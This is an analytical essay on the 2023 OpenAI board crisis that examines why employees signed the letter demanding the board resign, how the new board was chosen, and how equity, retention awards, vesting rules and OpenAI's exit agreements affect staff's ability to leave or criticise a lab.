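The best-documented reasons for signing are Sutskever's and Murati's, because both testified under oath in 2026. Sutskever, whose memo had also accused Altman of setting executives against one another, said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Neither he nor Murati described signing out of admiration for Altman.

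Murati testified that Altman had been "creating chaos" and had sometimes deceived her, but she still wanted him to remain chief executive. In The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, she said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after his dismissal. Her account is fairly convincing, since by 2026 she ran a rival start-up and had no obvious reason to make Altman sound indispensable.

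However, Sutskever and Murati are unusual witnesses because they had more reason than most staff to feel responsible for the company's survival. Sutskever had helped to cause the crisis, and Murati had been interim chief executive for part of it. An engineer who had joined that summer might have been thinking mostly about their own job.

Fear of collapse is also hard to separate from money. If OpenAI had collapsed, its equity would have become nearly worthless, including Sutskever's $4 billion share. He may still have been sincere about his reasons, since he had spent eight years building the company and could easily have cared about both his work and his money. But a collapse would have destroyed both, so his decision to prevent it cannot show which mattered more to him.

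People who cared only about OpenAI's mission could have reasoned similarly. One LessWrong commenter suggests that a safety researcher might have expected to do more good at Microsoft, alongside the people building the most advanced models, than at what was left of OpenAI. Such a researcher would have had reason to sign and leave even without equity.

An employee could want the company to survive and still be unhappy with how the dispute ended. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, Piedmont Exedra reported. She stayed for about another year, then left when OpenAI dissolved her team.

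By Monday the main threat to OpenAI's survival was that its staff would leave. The company could probably have survived losing Altman, but not losing 700 employees. Employees who saw their colleagues signing had good reason to fear a collapse, and the quickest way to prevent one was to help the letter succeed. So the letter itself may have caused some of the fear that led people to sign it.

### Loyalty to Altman

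The early resignations of Brockman and three senior researchers are the best evidence that some staff acted out of loyalty. People who cared only about their equity would have waited to see whether the share sale went ahead. However, anger at the directors would also explain the resignations.

On Saturday night, a day before Microsoft announced anything, most employees publicly voiced support for Altman and Brockman. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team* calls it "the night of a hundred hearts". This shows that support for Altman was already wide before anyone had a guaranteed job elsewhere. But posting support is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. The press had also reported by Saturday that the share sale was in trouble, so employees worried about the sale had as much reason to post as those devoted to Altman.

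Altman and Brockman may also have encouraged this support. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the board heard reports that the two men were calling employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." She was repeating what others had told the board, and she had lost her seat in the dispute, so the exact words are uncertain. But Altman probably did call staff, since he wanted his job back.

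Loyalty to Altman explains the first resignations well, but it is a poor explanation for the last few hundred signatures. Hundreds of employees had joined within the past year, and many of them probably barely knew him. Business Insider's sources did not describe personal devotion to him either.

### Pressure to sign, and who wrote the letter

Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Leopold Aschenbrenner said the same under his own name, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he did not sign the letter, "despite pressure to do so". Aschenbrenner was a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

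Aschenbrenner refused to sign the letter, although he agreed with part of it. By Monday morning he thought the directors should probably resign, because they had lost the employees' trust. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. This is slightly unfair, since the signatories asked for two lead independent directors, but they also suggested who those directors should be and did not ask for the rest of the board to be independent. He had the same financial reason to sign as many of his colleagues, since he had not reached his vesting cliff and equity worth close to $1 million was still unvested.

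Very few other employees left the letter unsigned. Patel suggested about eight, and Aschenbrenner agreed that there were not many. Monday's count in The Irish Times leaves 23 people who had not signed, though some may have signed later or been unreachable. Aschenbrenner thought the most senior non-signers were Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever. Both had left OpenAI by the time of the interview.

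OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, saying he had leaked information. He says a company lawyer first asked him whether he was loyal to OpenAI and what he had been doing "during the OpenAI board events". This is one side of a bitter dispute, and he believes a memo he wrote about poor security was a major reason he was fired. If his account is accurate, managers were still interested several months later in how employees had behaved that weekend.

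Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, points out that a large share of the non-signers had left within six months. He suggests that they may have chosen to go because they disagreed with the company's direction, or that the company may have punished them. The people most willing to refuse were probably also the most likely to leave anyway, so the departures are weak evidence of punishment. Employees still had reason to fear refusing, because Altman might soon be their boss again and his supporters would know who had not signed. A LessWrong commenter compares the letter to elections in communist countries, where the party won 99% of the vote. The comparison is overdone, because OpenAI's employees could easily find other jobs, but they could plausibly have worried about being on a very short list of non-signers.

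Pressure to sign probably mattered most after the first few hundred people had signed. It cannot explain how the letter began, since somebody had to want the letter before anyone could push others to sign it.

It is also unclear who wrote the letter. It went out in the employees' name, and longtime staff, who had the most equity and influence, are the obvious candidates. But Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote on the Monday that she understood a venture capital firm had helped draft it. She did not name the firm or say how she knew. Both could be true if employees wrote the letter and an investor's lawyers or advisers then improved it.

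Thrive had the motive and the contacts to help. It had committed about $700 million to OpenAI, including its share of the tender offer, according to Stern. Shontell reports that Kushner and Lightcap spoke "around the clock" during the five days, though Lightcap remembered Kushner as supportive and not raising Thrive's investment in their first call. Stern thinks Thrive probably lobbied other investors and influenced the press coverage, and that the tender offer was its main source of leverage. But Kushner would not discuss the details, so Stern relied mostly on public sources. Stern does not say that Thrive worked on the letter.

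Help with the drafting would not make the signatures insincere, since people often sign things that lawyers have written for them. It would matter more if the investor had chosen the demands, because the staff would then have been using their threat to quit to support someone else's campaign. The evidence does not show that the investor chose them.

### What the directors left unexplained

The directors never told the staff what Altman had done, beyond their remark about his candour. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, in which the directors had come to distrust Altman but could not persuade executives and employees that he should go.

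The directors could have given staff an example or two of the behaviour that concerned them. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner later found out that it had approved only one. At trial she said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, though a pattern is harder to explain in a short announcement than a single offence.

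Employees had to weigh a visible loss against an accusation they could not assess without examples. Those who had never heard the directors' reasons could not reject them, and many may have believed that keeping the company together was the best way to serve OpenAI's charter, the document that sets out its mission. The signatures therefore do not support one LessWrong commenter's conclusion that nearly all of OpenAI's employees opposed the charter.

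People may also have signed because the lack of an explanation made them stop trusting the directors, a reason that had little to do with Altman, money or their colleagues. Another commenter, who works in finance, imagined an employee asking, "If this is how they treat the CEO, how will they treat me?" Aschenbrenner would not sign the letter but thought the directors should probably resign, which suggests that this distrust reached beyond Altman's supporters.

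A fuller explanation of Altman's firing might not have saved the directors. Sutskever had written down many of the accusations, and Murati had seen some of the same behaviour herself, yet both signed the letter. This suggests that by Monday, even people who believed the case against Altman thought the danger to the company mattered more. An honest account of the reasons would have had a better chance on Friday, before Microsoft's offer and the letter.

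### Telling the motives apart

The normal way to test whether money led people to sign is to check whether those with more equity were more likely to sign. That is almost impossible here because 97% of the company signed, and the 23 people who did not are too few and too unusual for a useful comparison.

Employees at two companies could sign the same letter in equal numbers but for very different reasons. At the first company, 97 of 100 employees sign at once to protect their equity. At the second, 30 sign out of loyalty, 40 more sign when they see that the company might collapse, and the last 27 sign because they do not want to stand out. If the directors refuse the letter's demands, employees at the first company will leave only if their equity is already lost or someone will replace it. At the second, the 30 loyal employees will probably leave, and the rest may wait to see who follows.

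The order in which people signed would be better evidence of their motives than the total. If money mattered most, employees with large vested holdings should have signed sooner than those with nothing to sell. But the people with the most equity had generally worked with Altman the longest and may also have signed early out of loyalty. Assuming no equity vested in an employee's first year, a better comparison would be between people hired just over a year before the crisis and people hired just under a year before. The two groups would have known Altman about equally well, but only the first would have had vested equity. If they signed about equally quickly, the chance to sell in December probably did not matter much, although both groups would still have cared about the value of their unvested equity.

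Messages from Sunday night could show who wrote the letter, who asked whom to sign, and what they said would happen to people who refused. An anonymous survey of employees that week would have helped measure the pressure to sign. Interviewing those employees now is less useful, because they know how the dispute ended and some still own a lot of OpenAI stock.

The best evidence of how many people were bluffing would be what they did on Monday and Tuesday besides signing. Some may have spoken to Microsoft's recruiters, applied to other start-ups or asked a lawyer what would happen to their equity. An employee who had accepted another job by Tuesday evening was almost certainly not bluffing, whatever their reason for wanting to leave.

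## Did the staff hold OpenAI's leadership to account or overrule those who tried?

OpenAI's staff helped drive out three of the four directors who had dismissed Sam Altman. Some legal scholars think this saved the company from a reckless board, while others think it disabled the only body that could remove the chief executive. They agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the directors had good enough reasons and whether employees with valuable equity were the right people to judge.

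### The case that staff corrected the board

Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, make the scholarly case for the staff. They argue that a nonprofit can do without shareholders to keep its managers honest, because employees who joined for the mission will defend it. In their view OpenAI's staff served as "a check against misguided board action". Step by step, the argument is:

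1. The directors dismissed Altman abruptly and without adequate reasons.
2. The dismissal endangered OpenAI's mission.
3. Nobody with a formal vote could reverse it.
4. The staff understood the mission and cared about it, so they were fit to correct the directors.

The best evidence that the directors acted badly comes from WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired in December 2023 to review the dismissal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the old board rushed the decision without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to its concerns, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

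In the directors' favor, WilmerHale also concluded that they had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had described their reasons accurately. A board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't require dismissal. The two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, so they had some interest in a finding that the deal was sound. OpenAI released only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence.

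The directors may have had a reason to hurry. If they believed Altman was misleading them, warning him would have given him time to rally staff and investors, which is roughly what he did once they had fired him. That could justify surprising him, but it hardly justifies telling the staff so little afterwards.

It is harder to show that the staff rescued the mission. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty "to allow the company to die", but the company was in danger of collapse mostly because the staff had threatened to leave. Microsoft's job offer also came before the staff's letter. Hwang and Lund place it hours after, which makes the staff look more independent than they were.

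Nobody could vote to overrule OpenAI's directors. The state attorneys general can enforce a nonprofit's duties in court, but could not have settled the matter in a weekend.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the staff were fit to judge. Hwang and Lund point out that OpenAI's mission had attracted researchers from better-paying companies such as Google and Facebook. But that was in its early years, and most of the 2023 staff had joined after OpenAI began granting equity. A group who thought the company had become too commercial had already left to found Anthropic. They would have been among the employees most likely to side with a cautious board, but they were no longer there to object, like the demanding shippers in Hirschman's example who abandoned the Nigerian railways.

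Hwang and Lund accept that enforcement by employees can do harm as well as good, but they think it works better at nonprofits. As a contrast, they cite Amazon, where more than 450 employees signed a letter in 2018 demanding that the company stop selling facial recognition software to the police. Amazon refused. The different outcomes may have less to do with nonprofit status than with what the employees demanded. Amazon's employees wanted the company to give up revenue, whereas OpenAI's staff wanted the same thing as its investors.

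### The case that staff disabled the board

OpenAI's investors had no vote, so only the directors could hold the chief executive to the mission. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, and her co-authors concluded that protecting OpenAI's charitable purposes would depend on how the directors carried out their duties. The strongest power such directors have is to dismiss the chief executive. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the Musk trial that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume that its allegations were true, so his testimony supports the general principle but not the accusations against Altman.

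Better evidence for the accusations comes from people who worked with Altman. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, testified that the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Mira Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times (2026). Her testimony is more credible because she had wanted him back, so she was not defending the dismissal. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so", the German broadcaster DW reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, but the case was not about whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

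WilmerHale found that the board dismissed the chief executive because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. This complicates the popular story of cautious directors fighting a reckless executive. But a loss of trust can still affect safety, because directors who cannot believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews cannot supervise safety, even if they have no objection to any particular product. McCauley made a similar connection when she testified that the board's doubts about its oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

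*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that the staff had a financial reason to resist the board and the power to do so. "Amoral drift" is a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the way market pressure makes companies abandon their social aims. They were thinking of pressure from shareholders. OpenAI guarded against that by giving investors no control, but it granted its employees and Microsoft large stakes in its future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they want profit as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

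Equity also changes how much risk employees want their company to take. Employees paid only a salary have reason to prefer a stable company, because they gain little if a gamble succeeds and may lose their jobs if it fails. Employees with equity get a large share of the gains. AI researchers also have less to fear from failure than most employees, since they can easily find other work.

The chapter acknowledges that its account of what happened inside OpenAI is speculative, and it says little about the other reasons people signed, such as fear that the company would collapse and pressure from colleagues. The argument can still hold if only some signatories were protecting their equity, as long as there were enough of them to make the threat dangerous. If several hundred essential employees will oppose any decision that greatly lowers the company's value, directors can use their main power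 only when doing so would not have that effect.

Hwang and Lund could reply that the directors undermined their own position by refusing to explain why they fired Altman. That is partly fair, but Murati and Ilya Sutskever signed the staff letter despite knowing much of the case against him.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) warned that the outcome could encourage employees at other companies to defy unpopular board decisions, and described it as "informal unionization without the actual union". Like a union, the staff collectively threatened to withdraw their labour, but unions usually bargain over pay and conditions and seldom try to choose the board.

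### Who replaced the directors

Taylor, as chairman, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined Adam D'Angelo on the board, replacing Sutskever, McCauley and Helen Toner. Both newcomers were considered "more investor-friendly" (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat but regained one in March 2024, when the board accepted WilmerHale's findings and declared its full confidence in him. Three others joined at the same time: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart.

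Microsoft helped choose the new directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a text thread from 21 November 2023, the day the board agreed to reinstate Altman, in which he discussed candidates with Satya Nadella, Brad Smith and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, did.

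That evening Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers, adding "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it, and Nadella offered to phone Summers.

Altman, whom the directors had just dismissed as chief executive, was therefore clearing his future supervisors with Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was formally free to do so, but the directors needed a deal that would bring back the staff, and Microsoft was offering those staff jobs. Still, Microsoft did not simply pick the board. Most of the people named in the thread were not appointed, and Altman's reluctance about Summers suggests that accepting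 him was a concession to the outgoing directors.

None of the people Nadella suggested as directors had a background in safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem. He wanted directors with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, the safety employee who worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience, had also watched OpenAI focus less on research and more on products. When OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied the company's readiness for AGI, she could have looked for another job there but saw none that would let her continue that work. She testified that the mission would be hard to achieve without it.

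The board later regained some technical expertise when Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety, joined. Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer in the November settlement, but Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024) reported that it gave up the role in July 2024 under growing regulatory scrutiny, which ended its direct view of the board's meetings. The enlarged board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could help directors hear complaints without relying on the chief executive.

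The most important formal protections came from outside the company. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted that the nonprofit keep control. Under the 2025 structure, the nonprofit appoints every director of the for-profit company, and those directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. These powers are strong on paper, but they do not stop employees from leaving, and a committee that blocked a very profitable model might face the same kind of revolt that the directors faced in 2023.

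### Could a better board have held out?

Fried and Reiter blame the design of the board more than the staff. They call directors like OpenAI's "self-appointed mission guardians" because these directors choose their own successors and can override investors. The usual worry is that such guardians will do too little to resist the pursuit of profit, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, harming both investors and the mission. Their other example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to end sales in Israel. Its owner, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell there.

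Fried and Reiter argue that when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they nearly wiped out the investors, failed to remove him and lost their own seats. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to found competing companies, and they conclude that OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. This is plausible, but the departures do not prove it, since both might have left anyway. The account also understates the staff's role. If most employees had accepted the dismissal, Altman would have gone, and the directors, with the same powers, might have achieved what they wanted.

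Roberto Tallarita, a professor of corporate law, doubts that any design could have solved the problem. Reviewing his work for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss scholarship, Matteo Gatti explains that a company can adopt rules that restrain profit-seeking, but an investor can hire its people and put them to work without those rules. Microsoft was preparing to do this with Altman and his colleagues, which would have been much like buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders. Investors would also tend to avoid a company that had truly made profit impossible.

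Tallarita still thinks the choice of directors matters. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) summarises his view that AI companies need directors with more "cognitive distance", who see the risks differently from the people building the technology. He thought the old board may have had too many AI experts for this and the new one too many conventional business people. But he expected that governments would have to take over controlling catastrophic risks. Unlike a board, a law can bind every company that might hire the staff.

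### Would staff go along with a pause?

Firing a chief executive tests a board's power only indirectly, because nobody knows whether OpenAI would have become safer without Altman. A clearer test would be for a lab to pause training of more capable models until it has met some safety condition. Many employees would lose from a pause, because the value of their equity depends heavily on expected progress and researchers who train frontier models would have little of their usual work to do. Rivals that had not paused would be glad to hire them.

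In the first section's model, suppose staying is worth 12 to a researcher while the lab operates normally. A pause lowers the value of the researcher's equity by 4 and the value of the work by 1, so staying is now worth 7. If a rival's offer is worth 10, the researcher leaves. Directors who expect many such departures will count them as a drawback of pausing, and may never try it.

The departures could also undo some of a pause's intended benefits. If the pausing lab employed 20% of the world's frontier researchers and lost half of them to its rivals, the rivals' research staff would grow by an eighth, from 80% of the total to 90%. The newcomers would also bring knowledge of the pausing lab's methods. The lab would fall behind less cautious competitors, whose work would speed up.

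A lab could prepare its employees by telling recruits on their first day that it expects to pause at some point and that their equity may then lose much of its value. People who disliked the idea could work elsewhere, and those who stayed would have less reason to feel cheated. An early version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its rules for developing more capable models, committed the company to planning its management and finances for a pause. However, warning recruits early may lead some of the best researchers to choose a rival from the start.

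Employees would also need something to do. They could build products with existing models, develop narrow systems such as ones that predict protein structures, or move to safety research. The lab could assign each person a "pause role" in advance, or offer long paid leave. Work would change little for much of the company, because people who run servers or clean data can do much the same for a different project. Software companies reorganise large teams fairly often, so this is not unrealistic.

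It would be hardest for the frontier researchers. The right safety work would depend on what had caused the pause, so it is difficult to plan in detail, and a tiny safety team could not suddenly absorb hundreds of people. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a lab might announce a pause and continue to advance. It is also debatable whether these researchers should do the safety work. They know the most capable models best, but they have spent years in a culture that rewards building bigger ones and stand to become very rich if building resumes, so other institutions might use the time better.

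Pay is the most direct remedy. If the lab in the example replaced the researcher's lost 4 with cash, staying would be worth 11 during the pause, and the rival's offer of 10 would no longer be enough. A lab could do this by paying more in cash or by buying back shares. Both are expensive. Buying out OpenAI's staff in November 2023 would have cost about $25 billion, according to an estimate that circulated at the time. *Amoral Drift* points out that start-ups pay in equity because they lack cash, and a lab would be trying to raise the money just as a pause made investors more nervous.

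The chapter considers tying equity to safety instead. Employees would receive more shares after, say, three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that has drifted towards profit could set easy goals. Some dangers may also appear long after the shares have vested. Another proposal is for labs to sell bonds that they need not repay if they meet their social goals, but it would be hard to find enough investors willing to lend on those terms.

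A pause by every leading lab would reduce researchers' incentive to leave more than any of these schemes. If no rival offered frontier work, the value of the outside option in the example might fall from 10 to 6, and the researcher would stay without extra pay. Employees could still resist by lobbying or joining new companies, so someone would have to enforce the pause. Governments might do that, or they might instead take control of the labs, forbid researchers from changing employers and continue development for military reasons. Employees' incentives would then matter much less.

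### What is known about what staff want

All of this assumes that most capability researchers would rather continue than pause. If they wanted a pause and managers refused, they could punish that recklessness by leaving. Whether exit makes a lab more or less careful therefore depends on what its staff want, and there is little evidence about that.

The November 2023 letter is weak evidence of how staff would respond to a pause, because its demands concerned who should run OpenAI. Staff might respond differently if they knew the reasons for the pause and the company had agreed to share the costs.

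Some employees want more caution. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly for that reason, Campbell left when she could no longer do the work she thought necessary, and in 2026 some lab staff signed a statement on slowing development. But signing a public statement is usually a smaller sacrifice than giving up equity. Resignations also leave fewer cautious employees at a lab, so one that has lost many of them may face less resistance from staff when it takes risks and more when it tries to pause.

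Staff are also unlikely to agree with one another. A safety researcher may welcome a pause that leaves a capability researcher idle, while an engineer who maintains the servers may care mainly about whether the company survives. The preferences of the few people a lab can't replace may therefore matter more than those of the majority. An anonymous survey could ask those few people whether they would stay through a one-year pause that halved the value of their equity, and whether their answer would change if rivals paused too. This would be more informative than asking whether they care about safety, since almost everyone at a lab can sincerely answer yes.

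## Do unvested equity and retention pay weaken the threat to leave?

Employees who quit lose their unvested equity, but how much this costs them depends on where they go next. A rival lab can replace most of what a researcher gives up, while a university or charity usually can't replace any of it. Unvested equity therefore does more to keep people in the industry than to keep them at one company.

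### What a researcher loses by leaving

Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $4 million of equity that vests evenly over four years. After 18 months, $1.5 million has vested and $2.5 million has not. If the share price has risen fivefold since the grant, the unvested part is worth $12.5 million, and the researcher loses all of it by quitting.

The loss falls to $2.5 million if a rival offers $10 million in new equity, but stays at $12.5 million if the researcher moves to a university or nonprofit that offers none. A researcher who wants to leave the industry because they think all of it is reckless therefore loses five times as much as one who simply prefers another lab.

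Most of this loss comes from the rise in the share price. Without that rise, the researcher would forfeit only $2.5 million, and the rival's offer would be a large raise. A fivefold rise is not extreme in this industry. According to Particle.news's *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*, early grants at OpenAI have risen more than 100-fold in value.

The comparison slightly overstates the rival's offer, because its grant also has to vest. If it vests evenly over four years, the researcher earns $2.5 million a year there, compared with $5 million a year by staying. After two and a half years, when the old grant would have finished vesting, the researcher has $6.25 million instead of $12.5 million, and has to stay another 18 months to collect the rest. The rival's shares may grow faster, though, so anyone who changes labs is partly betting on which company will do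 better.

If the share price then stays level, the cost of leaving falls as the grant vests, to $5 million after three years and nothing after four. Employers often make new grants before the old ones fully vest, so that a valued employee always has unvested equity.

Some employees accept the loss, as Jacob Coxon did by leaving before vesting. But very few would be willing to give up $12.5 million, so a check on management that required it would depend on very few people.

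### Retention bonuses and counteroffers

In August 2025, the day before the expected launch of GPT-5, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that some of them would receive a "special one-time award", citing "movement in the market" for AI talent. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI offers special bonuses to retain AI talent* (2025), about 1,000 people, roughly a third of the workforce, qualified. Top researchers could receive a payment in the "mid-single-digit millions", and engineers could expect hundreds of thousands of dollars on average. OpenAI planned to pay in quarterly instalments over two years, and employees could choose stock, cash or a mixture.

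An award of $4 million would come to $500,000 a quarter. If the payments stop when an employee leaves, as they normally do with retention pay, the award raises the cost of moving to the rival in the example from $2.5 million to $6.5 million, and the cost of moving to the university from $12.5 million to $16.5 million. The rival can add $4 million to its offer, but the university can't. After the rival raises its offer, changing labs may cost the employee no more than before, while leaving the industry costs $4 million more.

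The award covered safety staff as well as people working on products and on larger models. Altman said the reason was competition for talent, and there is no sign that he meant to discourage dissent. But a safety researcher who resigned in protest that autumn would have given up the remaining instalments.

For most employees, ordinary equity probably mattered more than the special award. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* puts OpenAI's spending on stock pay in 2025 at about $6 billion, nearly half of its projected revenue. That is an average of about $2 million for each of its roughly 3,000 employees. An engineer with a special award of $400,000 would receive $50,000 a quarter from it, which is unlikely to decide whether they stay.

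A counteroffer is retention pay for one employee who has an offer from another employer. OpenAI's award was in effect a counteroffer to a third of the company, made before most of those employees had asked for one. Individual counteroffers can weaken a collective threat to leave more than a broad award can, because leaders can offer them to the employees they most need.

Suppose, as in the first section, that a walkout by all 100 employees would cost the leaders 40 and that conceding would cost 10, but that ten of those employees account for 25 of the 40. If the leaders see a 50% chance of a walkout, refusing has an expected cost of 20, so they should concede. Now suppose they persuade the ten to stay. A walkout by the other 90 would cost only 15, for an expected cost of 7.5, so the leaders can refuse as long as keeping the ten costs less than 2.5.

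Employees could try to prevent this by promising one another not to accept separate deals, but such a promise would be hard to enforce because counteroffers are usually private. Money also may not satisfy a researcher who objects to the company's conduct, such as shortened safety tests, because a raise leaves that conduct unchanged. If the researcher stays anyway, the leaders learn that they can settle this kind of objection with money.

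### Shorter cliffs

Labs have reduced one financial cost of leaving. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cut its vesting cliff from 12 months to six in April 2025, then told staff in December that it was ending the cliff. xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025.

Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the one-year cliff as a retention device that technology start-ups have used for decades. Carta, which sells software for managing company shares, suggests that OpenAI now worries more about failing to hire a top researcher than about one who leaves after six months with a lot of money.

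Removing a one-year vesting cliff has a fairly small effect on the cost of leaving. An employee with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years who quits after nine months gets nothing if there is a cliff and $750,000 if there isn't. Either way, they lose the other $3.25 million. After the first year, the cliff makes no difference.

OpenAI's decision to end its vesting restriction for new hires may do more for those who want to speak up. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, quotes the Journal's explanation that the change would let new staff take risks "without fear of being let go" before their first equity arrived. OpenAI was probably thinking of ambitious projects that might fail. But under the old rule, a newcomer who angered a manager and was fired in the eleventh month could also lose nearly a year's equity, which was a good reason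 to keep quiet about a safety problem until that equity vested.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened to take equity that departing employees had already earned. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this on 17 May. In a passage reposted by the software developer Simon Willison, she described an exit agreement that barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

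*Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that under OpenAI's employment contract, departing employees would lose their vested profit participation units unless they signed a "general release". A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events. Employees learned only when they left that the papers also contained a non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI offered them nothing in return except equity they already had.

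Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. He told Piper that he had "gradually lost trust" in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. He estimated that the equity he was risking made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Refusing kept him free to criticise the company in public. People who had signed could not mention the agreement, so few others could discuss it openly.

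Altman replied the next day in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it. He called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI.

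Piper then published company documents that made this account harder to believe. One letter told a departing employee that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed documents that gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' equity. He may have done so without reading every clause, but several of his most senior colleagues had clearly been using the threat.

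OpenAI backed down within about a week of the first report. *OpenAI Fallout*, an article on LessWrong, quotes CNBC's account of a memo in which OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed the exit papers. OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had been prepared to lose.

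OpenAI's threat to take vested equity might not have held up in court. *Call for attorneys* argues that a contract generally can't impose new terms unless each side gives something in return, and OpenAI was offering people only what they already owned. But its author had not seen the contracts and warns that California law might differ. An employee deciding whether to sign could not be sure of winning. If someone has $7.5 million of vested equity and thinks there is a 20% chance that a court would let OpenAI take it, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $1.5 million before legal fees. A clause that is probably unenforceable can therefore still silence people.

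### Why vested equity is different

Losing unvested equity is a cost of leaving, because employees who leave give up pay for work they will not do. OpenAI threatened former employees' vested equity, so they could lose pay for work they had already done because of what they said after leaving.

The two costs also move in opposite directions over time. If the share price in the earlier example stays at five times its original level, the researcher faces these amounts:

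| Time at the company | Unvested equity lost by leaving | Vested equity at risk for criticising the company |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $12.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 3 years | $5 million | $15 million |
| 4 years | $0 | $20 million |

After four years, the researcher can leave without forfeiting anything, but stands to lose $20 million by speaking out. OpenAI's longest-serving employees, who were likely to know the most about how it was run, therefore had the most to lose under its exit agreement. A rival's offer does not remove the problem, because a rival will readily pay a researcher to join but has less reason to cover what the researcher would lose by criticising a former employer.

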